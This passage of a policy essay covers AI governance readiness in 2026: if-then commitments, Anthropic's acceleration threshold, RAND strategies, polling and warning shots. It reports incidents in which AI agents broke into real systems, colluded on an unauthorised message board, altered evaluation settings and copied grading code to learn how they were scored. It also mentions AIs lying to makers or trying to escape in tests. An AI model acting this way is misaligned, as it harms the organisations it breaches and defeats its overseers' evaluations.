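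People can shorten the remaining work by preparing now. They can build collections of tasks with known answers, train enough reviewers and agree on what evidence would justify a launch. If the leading company left all of this until it had AGI, it could easily use up a 3.6-month lead before the safety research had properly begun.

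## Are institutions being made ready in time?

Evidence about whether an AI is safe to launch is useful only if somebody has the staff to examine it and the authority to block the launch. Governments can prepare for that job without knowing when superintelligence will arrive. They can hire experts, open testing laboratories, write rules that take effect when AI reaches an agreed level, and plan for emergencies. By December 2026 some of this work had begun, and break-ins by AI agents into the computers of real organisations had already tested it.

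### Staff, laboratories and incident reports

Sarma and colleagues favour spending on expertise and testing because neither depends on a particular AI design. A team that has learned to test language models can learn to test whatever replaces them, whereas lawmakers might have to rewrite a rule about language models from the beginning.

One proposal would give independent testing bodies steady funding instead of one-off grants and have them keep replacing their test questions, in some cases every month. If AGI could arrive in the late 2020s, an annual review would be too slow. The proposed monitoring would be closer to quantitative finance, where analysts follow many imperfect signals as they come in.

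Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already do some of this work. The British institute has tried out ways of testing models before release, which work only if AI companies trust outsiders with an unreleased product. Sarma and colleagues think these institutes, and private groups such as METR, lack the resources to keep up with the companies.

Tests miss some problems, so officials also need reports of what goes wrong in practice. Incident reporting requires few resources, but it depends on a company noticing the incident and promptly admitting to it.

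### Rules that start at a trigger

Holden Karnofsky proposes dealing with the unknown date through if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the basic form: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place. Karnofsky (2024) added, in a follow-up on which capabilities might serve as tripwires, that developers would delay using the model if necessary. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, only a small group of staff will have access until the company can reliably block such requests.

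People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree on such a rule. If the capability never arrives, the rule imposes very little burden. When Karnofsky wrote, he thought even the strongest models were not yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and he wanted a way to prepare without slowing the technology unnecessarily.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a trigger for the intelligence explosion itself, the point when AI has automated half of the labour in machine learning research. Sarma and colleagues propose almost the same trigger.

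A trigger has to come early enough for people to do something about it. Suppose an ability doubles every d months and the safeguard takes k months to build. The trigger should then be set no higher than

dangerous level / 2^(k/d).

By Kokotajlo's figure, the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months. If a dangerous ability grows at that rate and the safeguard against it takes a year to build, the trigger for starting work on the safeguard should be set at an eighth of the dangerous level. A company that waits until the dangerous level to start will have its safeguard a year late, unless it pauses AI development in the meantime.

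This calculation assumes that someone can measure the ability, which is getting harder, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In March, the top of METR's range for one model was about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the measurement error alone equals more than 14 months of progress, longer than the year the safeguard needed.

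Sarma and colleagues point out that no single AI milestone has changed policy much so far. They would therefore use indicators to organise regular assessments and give officials a shared vocabulary, without committing anyone in advance to a particular response. This is more realistic than an automatic rule, but officials can hold an assessment and then do nothing.

To stop people from getting used to each new danger, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that they imagine the commitments they would have written in 2020. One might have been to pause development if AI appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have now done, or nearly done, everything on the essay's list, so it concludes that companies should pause. But people in 2020 had never seen today's systems and could have picked poor thresholds, as Amodei says his company did with much more recent ones.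 Still, anyone who thinks an old threshold was wrong should be able to explain what they have learned since. If the only change is that the danger now seems familiar, the original threshold was probably better.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, includes a trigger of the kind MacAskill and Moorhouse want. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the version in force since July. The company crosses the threshold when it sees or expects improvement in its models' abilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to, for instance, more computing power.

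In early November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The same week, METR published its estimate of a roughly twofold speedup, which Scripps News reported to a general audience in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold.

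Nobody can be sure whether Anthropic has reached the threshold, because it lies well inside METR's wide range of plausible values. The answer also depends on the rule's wording. Anthropic has probably reached the threshold if the rule covers all of the company's acceleration, but may be slightly short if it covers only AI's contribution, which Lifland and colleagues put at 1.7-fold.

The labour trigger could go off at a different time from the speed trigger. Suppose AI takes over a share a of the research labour and does it instantly, and the staff spend all their time on the rest. Research then goes

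1 / (1 − a)

times as fast, so automating half the labour doubles the speed. But researchers also wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. If waiting takes up half of a project's time, automating half of the labour shortens the whole project only by a quarter, and research goes 1.33 times as fast. That company would have passed the trigger that MacAskill and Moorhouse proposed while remaining far below Anthropic's.

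METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found a similar problem with an earlier warning level. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could check this only because Anthropic gave it access to a lot of private data. Anthropic could redact what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on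 trust, and METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. A government inspector could read the same evidence, keep it secret, and act on it.

### Emergency plans

RAND has run a series of crisis games set after the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which players faced a robot insurgency. The players concluded that a successful response would depend on preparing beforehand. They particularly wanted a detailed response plan, tougher infrastructure, and experts who could quickly analyse an AI or a cyberattack.

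Sytsma (2026), a later report in the same series, draws on 26 games about severe economic disruption caused by AI. Participants in these games wanted playbooks ready in case public trust, the economy and technical control all broke down at the same time.

A plan also has to specify who may set aside normal procedures. In a third set of games, described by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted the US government to act more aggressively, which would have meant bypassing its usual processes. If officials improvise these exceptions during a crisis, they could easily give a few people more power than anyone intended, so lawmakers should set the limits while they have time to debate them.

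Games can reveal gaps, as Crimson Contagion did before Covid, but they show only what the players believe would help. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* recommends a more basic step for Europe, which is for the president of the European Commission to request a report on AGI preparedness with the same political weight as Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the European economy.

### RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy

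In September 2026 RAND published a strategy for a government that doesn't know when superintelligence will come or how dangerous it will be. *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* recommends "Freedom of Action", which means paying now to keep several policies possible. Clark (2026) summarises its four parts in *Import AI 473*. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in how the government treats AI companies.

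The United States would fund AI safety, protect people's control over their own affairs and prepare society for disruption. It would learn to track advanced AI and computing power at home and abroad, and develop technology for verifying agreements. It would overhaul its security agencies. It would also help citizens, firms and officials respond, partly through better information and emergency plans prepared in advance.

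RAND compares seven strategies the country might eventually need. The right-hand column of the table shows how RAND's five uncertainties apply to them: how close the danger is, whether people and AI can live together stably, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme.

| Strategy | What the United States would do | When it makes most sense |
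|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress rivals | One country can gain and keep a decisive lead |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China | Coexistence with AI is possible and rivals will cooperate |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, phased releases, independent tests and the ability to recover | Coexistence is possible and incidents are survivable |
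| Moratorium | Seek a global halt above set thresholds that countries can verify | Danger is close and countries will hold back |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and stop foreign programmes, by force if necessary | Danger is close and suppression works |
| Continuity of society | Build scattered, self-sufficient settlements | Everything else has failed |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets and rapid improvement to make AI safe | Holding AI back is more dangerous than building it |

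Some earlier RAND work made similar arguments. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argued for a system in which people keep meaningful control, protected by a stable security arrangement between rivals. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advised avoiding disaster on the way to AGI and preserving long-term options, without trying to win or slow a race.

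Keeping options open is worthwhile only if officials learn which one they need while they can still switch. Suppose that the right strategy is worth V and the wrong one nothing, and that there is a probability p that danger is close. A government that has to choose now will pick whichever case is more likely. If q is the chance that clear evidence arrives in time, keeping both strategies available adds

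q × (the smaller of p and 1 − p) × V.

If p is 40 percent and q is 50 percent, this comes to 0.2 × V, so the government should pay up to a fifth of the value of getting the strategy right. If Ord is correct that the uncertainty will last until events are under way, q is much smaller, and so is the amount worth paying.

Clark's main conclusion is that the United States would have to spend a lot of money on verification equipment and trained inspectors for agreements it might never sign, and on crisis plans that need regular updating. Some options also conflict. A government that openly tries to dominate China in AI will find it harder to persuade China to accept a moratorium later, so keeping that option open might mean developing AI more slowly now. Clark thinks current American policy is mostly acceleration, like improving a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts, headlights or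 brakes.

### Laws and company rules in December 2026

The transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois are binding, but disclosure does not by itself stop a release.

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, announced in October, is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In November Trump told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

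The federal government can act quickly without a new law. The Commerce Department did so in June when it cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models, and the Federal Trade Commission has used its consumer protection powers to subpoena Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in October. The June executive order on encryption looks more like preparation, since it gave agencies fixed deadlines. But it could do that because NIST had spent eight years producing standards for the agencies to adopt, and no equivalent standards exist for AI safety.

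The European Union passed a broad AI law early and then delayed part of it. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties cover uses such as recruitment and medical devices. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which matter more for superintelligence, so the delay is a limited setback, but it shows that legal deadlines can move. If Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast is right, AI that outperforms the best human researchers could exist before either set of postponed duties applies.

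OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a company's if-then commitment. It rates dangerous abilities, with "critical" as the highest rating. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out critical hacking abilities in one of its models. About a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had dismantled its Preparedness team, which judged whether models had reached the dangerous levels. Bilge (2026) relays both stories in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence.

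A company can give work to other employees, so the loss of a team doesn't prove that OpenAI stopped assessing its models. But outsiders find it harder to judge whether a promise still holds when the people responsible for it have changed. A legal duty to keep a qualified, independent assessor would still apply after a reorganisation.

### The break-ins of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher measures.

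That three-month gap is the clearest failure in the year's record. If the agent had exposed patients' records or left a way back into the system, officials could not have responded until September. By mid-October, according to Fortune's count, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, happened in July during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scored. According to an OpenAI account quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, on 19 July five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed the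 evaluation's settings and copied private grading code.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The response to Hugging Face was better than in Australia, because outside investigators published an account within weeks. But METR is a private group, and the state's lawsuit came four months after the attack. A court can punish a company or make it change its practices, but it acts far too slowly to contain an agent that is still spreading.

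The order of events at OpenAI is also worrying. A threshold for dangerous hacking should give a company warning before its models attack anyone. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the company announced in August that it could no longer rule out the critical level. Even if the announcement concerned a different model, the warning came after an attack.

Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had ignored signs that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed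 that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests.

A shared reporting system that circulated the first case within days might have led the other companies to check whether their test computers were really isolated. Aviation authorities similarly warn every airline about a fault found in one aircraft. Government testers in Britain reported one further case involving an Anthropic model, which suggests that a public testing body can find problems as well as receive reports of them.

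The incidents seem to have changed federal policy only a little. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), Nikola Jurkovic, who has contributed to METR's research, suggests that lobbying Washington for a pause would become worthwhile only after an incident about ten times as severe as the one involving Hugging Face. He believes that superintelligence could well arrive by early 2028 and that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause, or a much slower pace, within six to 12 months. He would therefore concentrate on persuading the companies and the government of California.

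### Making the date a choice

Some people want governments to decide when superintelligence arrives, rather than build institutions for an unknown date that somebody else will decide. The best-developed proposal is "Plan A", a scenario published in *AI 2040* in July (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays it until 2040.

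The deal makes all AI research public. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders and then improve their models slowly, while governments watch one another's work and enforce limits. The scenario also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence in which countries can destroy each other's computing hardware if the deal collapses.

AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but doesn't expect governments to follow it. Even in the plan, which is written as a story, governments act only just in time. The group chose a story because it thinks most AI policies look less convincing once someone tries to describe, step by step, how they would succeed. It asks critics to compare Plan A with other actual plans, not with a vague hope that things will turn out well.

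Its schedule may already be too late. Several of the same people now expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027 unless someone slows development, about two years before a deal in 2029.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected that the list of traits would make some of today's AI illegal. A ban has to cover precursors to take effect before superintelligence exists, but the earlier it applies, the more it also restricts useful software.

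Both proposals depend on verification. Inspectors can find a large data centre and check whether it is running, but they can't easily tell what a program is for. Better methods also reduce the computing power a secret project needs, and Plan A would publish those methods for everybody. Its supporters reply that open research would let many countries notice a dangerous development, and they have written separate supplements on covert projects and inspection. METR's experience is discouraging because, even with a willing company and extensive access, it could give only a rough estimate of how much AI progress had sped up.

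Competition is a bigger obstacle for the Act than for Plan A, since an American law can't stop a Chinese company. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts, without really showing, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control its own AI. This weakens the argument that reaching superintelligence first would be safe, but it doesn't remove the need for a deal with China.

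The last objection is that people would die during a delay whom faster progress could have saved. At today's death rate, roughly 620 million people would die during the ten years that Plan A adds. Slower progress would still bring some new medicines, so the delay would account for only part of that number. Under some of Bostrom's assumptions, the best delay is nearly ten years if the starting risk is high, but only months if it is moderate. Someone who thinks the risk is moderate could therefore reject Plan A and still support a short pause.

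Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would target the intelligence explosion directly and leave most uses of AI alone. But AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, so Congress would have to decide how much automated research to allow. Inspectors would also need to see the internal evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

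## Does public awareness help, and can it be built in advance?

A ban on AI that builds better AI would cost companies money and delay products that people want. Congress is unlikely to pass one unless voters will accept both. Awareness could also help before any vote, because officials who take superintelligence seriously can start earlier on work that takes a long time, and workers who expect AI to change their jobs can save money or retrain.

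### Whose awareness matters

Some preparations need only a few informed people. NIST began replacing the internet's encryption in 2016, and most internet users never heard about it. When British organisations were slow to fix the year 2000 bug, it was because their senior managers hadn't understood it. Public opinion matters more when a measure needs people's votes, money or daily cooperation, as lockdowns did.

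Public concern also affects officials, because politicians act partly on what they think voters want. In April 2026 senior congressional staff named the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in November. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that 93 percent included inflation and the cost of living, and 6 percent included AI or data centres. A senator could be privately alarmed about superintelligence and still decide against a political fight over it.

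### Anthropic's staff and the public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but different expectations of what it would do next. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

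In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The public may therefore need little persuading that very capable AI would disrupt the economy, though they mostly expect it to take longer.

Anthropic's staff can see unreleased models, but they also chose to work for an AI company and gain if it succeeds. Todd's scoring of recent forecasts suggests the staff are probably closer to the truth than the public.

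Knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily make people more afraid of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 73 percent of AI experts were positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23 percent of the American public. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29 percent of frequent users expected AI to be good for the country over the next 10 years, compared with 9 percent of people who hadn't used it in the past month. People who like AI are more likely to use it, so these figures don't prove that using it changed anyone's mind. Still, a campaign that only taught people about AI could leave them less willing to restrict it.

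### What Americans believe

Surveys about AI can mislead when people volunteer to take them. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites an online poll that anyone could sign up for, in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel, it found 3 percent. Roser therefore compared only surveys with random samples, including five from 2026, and in every survey compared, more people viewed AI negatively than positively.

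The table gives results from two of those surveys, by Pew Research Center (2026) and Annenberg, and from three others that asked about the speed or dangers of AI. AP-NORC (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) each ran one. The magazine *The Argument* commissioned the third, which Jain (2026) discusses in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

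| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June | How the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults, June–July | AI's impact on the United States over 10 years | 39% negative, 18% positive, 35% equal |
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, September | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast |
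| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults, September | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Jain | 3,008 registered voters, May–June | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and a person who thinks the chance is 5 percent can sensibly be very concerned. Far fewer people hold the much stronger belief that extinction is likely. Quinnipiac's respondents also worried more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

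Americans have become more negative about AI. In 2021, Pew found about two people who were more concerned than excited for every one who was more excited than concerned. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a similar shift in a Quinnipiac poll from March, in which 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier.

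Most people also want the government to do more. In the AP-NORC poll, eight in ten thought it should prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. But people had little confidence in either party to manage AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

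### A worry that rarely decides votes

Only 6 percent of the voters in Jain's poll put AI among their top two issues. Although 27 percent thought human extinction from AI was likely, only about 2 percent thought so and also ranked AI that high. Some of the other 25 percent may expect the danger long after their own lifetimes, and many may think they can do nothing about it.

More people choose AI when they can pick as many issues as they like. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an October survey by AP-NORC in which 35 percent counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. But 85 percent chose the economy and 64 percent the Iran war, so congressional staff had been roughly right about their voters' priorities.

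People react faster to things near their homes. Annenberg surveyed largely the same people twice, about four months apart, and opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 percent, which is within the margin of error, and views of AI's overall impact barely changed. Similarly, voters in Jain's poll opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already feel AI's effects most.

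Lawmakers therefore have public support to act but little reason to hurry. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. Such support is easy to express in a survey, but nobody knows how much of it would last if a pause also delayed a cancer drug or cut the value of people's pensions.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

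Campaigners have tried to turn this mild support into pressure. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI, launched the Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories ask governments to ban the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

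*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. More than 50,000 people had signed by then, and the institute later counted 134,015.

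A poll the institute published with the Statement found that 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that, because the other 95 percent could include people who were undecided or wanted a race with rules.

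In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute followed up with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a broader appeal for AI that serves people instead of replacing them. It cites a survey of 1,004 likely voters in which more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI. The voters had to react to pairs of opposing statements, a format that can make opinions look firmer than they are. When Pew offered its respondents a middle answer, more than a third chose it.

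The clearest official result of the institute's work came that March, when Florida's governor told state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. The Statement's influence on superintelligence policy is harder to find. The act that Sanders and Casar proposed in September 2026 resembles the Statement, but it came 11 months later, after the summer's break-ins, so the timing doesn't show what prompted it. The leading companies have kept building stronger models, as they did after the same institute's March 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause and got more than 30,000 signatures.

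The Statement may still have made the subject easier to raise. Republicans who agreed with Bannon and Democrats who agreed with Rice could now call for a prohibition without looking eccentric. The students in Yudkowsky's example of the smoky room needed similar reassurance, because they had evidence of a fire but waited for others to react.

### Waiting for a warning shot

Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed *The Argument*'s poll with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make AI important to voters. Some people who want strict rules are counting on a warning shot, meaning a serious but survivable incident, to persuade the public and governments in a way that arguments haven't.

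Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book, because they think the signs will be unclear. Around 2010, people said that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in laboratory tests, but only some of the time and in artificial situations, so most people were not alarmed. Each slightly more competent attempt then seems like nothing new.

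They also expect that any disaster people survive would come from a fairly weak AI, since a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to react. The public could then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, for example, companies might argue that they had to build stronger AI quickly to defend against the next one.

Their last reason is that people respond badly to shocks. Covid killed millions, and scientists still disagree about whether it began with a laboratory accident. Yudkowsky and Soares would have expected even a small chance of such an accident to end the riskiest virus research, but in August 2025 the research was continuing around the world. President Trump had ordered a halt to federal funding for it that May, which slightly weakens the example, but the order came more than five years after the outbreak and didn't bind other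 countries.

Engineers also learn less from a warning shot when they don't understand the machine. After a fire killed the Apollo 1 crew in 1967, NASA could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI companies can't examine a model's failure that way. They usually retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

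The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations, are a partial test of these doubts. Politicians did respond, with a lawsuit in California, tougher plans in Australia and a proposed ban in Congress. Senator Chris Van Hollen called on the country to "pump the brakes" until it had rules, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

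The response nevertheless fits some of what Yudkowsky and Soares predicted. Several break-ins happened during tests with faulty isolation, so companies could treat them as problems with test equipment. The federal government still preferred cooperation to regulation. AI's mathematical breakthroughs and the coming elections also drew attention to AI that autumn, so it is hard to say how much effect the break-ins had by themselves. By late September, ControlAI's founder was already urging governments not to wait for another incident (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

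### How disasters change policy, and for how long

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how the public suddenly discovers a problem, demands a solution, learns what it would cost and gradually loses interest, even though the problem may be as bad as before. But Downs thought the agencies and programmes created during the burst of interest often survived it and kept doing useful work.

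In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared how American politicians reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Disasters changed policy more when an organised group already had proposals. A community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for better building rules and more research, but no equally effective group did the same after hurricanes. Congress had been arguing about oil spill laws for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, and it passed a major one within 17 months.

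Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same conclusion from a less admirable example, the Iraq War. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government, and they used the attacks of September 2001 to do it, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. They argue that a minor AI disaster could likewise lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government had prepared for one.

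Individual caution fades too. The economist Justin Gallagher found in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) that the number of flood insurance policies in American communities rose by about 9 percent after a flood, then fell to its earlier level within about a decade, even though the risk of another flood had hardly changed.

If an AI law followed the July 2026 break-ins as quickly as the oil law followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill, it would pass in December 2027. Lifland and colleagues think AI will probably surpass the best human researchers before then, so starting to draft a law after the next incident would probably be too late. Campaigners can prepare bills, train officials and find supporters in both parties while most voters are thinking about prices, and all of that would still be in place when attention returned to AI.

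### When an early alarm backfires

People who warn early may lose their credibility if nothing happens. How much they should lose depends on what they said. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster and a sceptic are equally likely to be right, and the sceptic sees almost no chance of superintelligence by a certain year. If the forecaster gave it a probability F and the year passes quietly, the listener's trust in the forecaster should fall from 50 percent to

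(1 − F) / (2 − F).

If a predicted event doesn't happen, trust falls only to 42 percent when the forecast was 27 percent, the chance Kokotajlo gave early in 2026 for 2028. It falls to 5 percent when the forecast was 95 percent. But listeners tend to remember the year and forget the percentage, and the title *AI 2027* makes that especially easy.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a higher rate of false warnings, presumably because residents had learned to ignore the siren. Campaigners warning about superintelligence can limit the harm from false alarms by tying their warnings to AI's abilities instead of dates, since a warning that we will need a safeguard once AI has a particular ability doesn't become false when a predicted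 date passes.

Another worry is that frightened people will give up, but evidence from other subjects is fairly reassuring. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined the results of 127 papers and found that frightening messages generally did change attitudes and behaviour. They worked better when they also told people what to do, and the study found no conditions in which they backfired. But many of those messages were about things a person can do alone, such as stopping smoking. Nobody can prevent superintelligence alone, so a warning without a realistic request, such as to support a particular bill, could still leave people feeling helpless.

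The risk with the best historical evidence is that warnings about a technology encourage people to build it. Fear of a German bomb led American scientists to build one, and fear of superintelligence helped to create OpenAI. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book. That May he emailed Elon Musk, who had also been warning about AI in public. Altman wrote that he doubted anyone could stop its development and thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The emails later became public in a lawsuit between them. They and several others announced OpenAI in December 2015.

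Altman has even credited Yudkowsky. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up AGI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, and a company founder has reasons to claim a noble motive rather than a commercial one. The private email is better evidence, because he wrote it before there was a company to defend. The warnings did persuade some rich and capable people to join the race to build AGI, but the email doesn't show that AI would have come much later without them. Google had already bought DeepMind, which was openly trying to build AGI, and other companies would eventually have noticed the same commercial opportunity.

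Governments can react in the same way. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

Warning people about superintelligence could encourage a race to build it, especially if the warning dwells on how much power the winner would have. The risk comes mostly from warning investors, executives and defence officials, because ordinary voters can't start an AI company or a weapons programme. But those investors, executives and officials also control the laboratories and budgets, so campaigners who want early preparation can't avoid the risk by talking only to the public.
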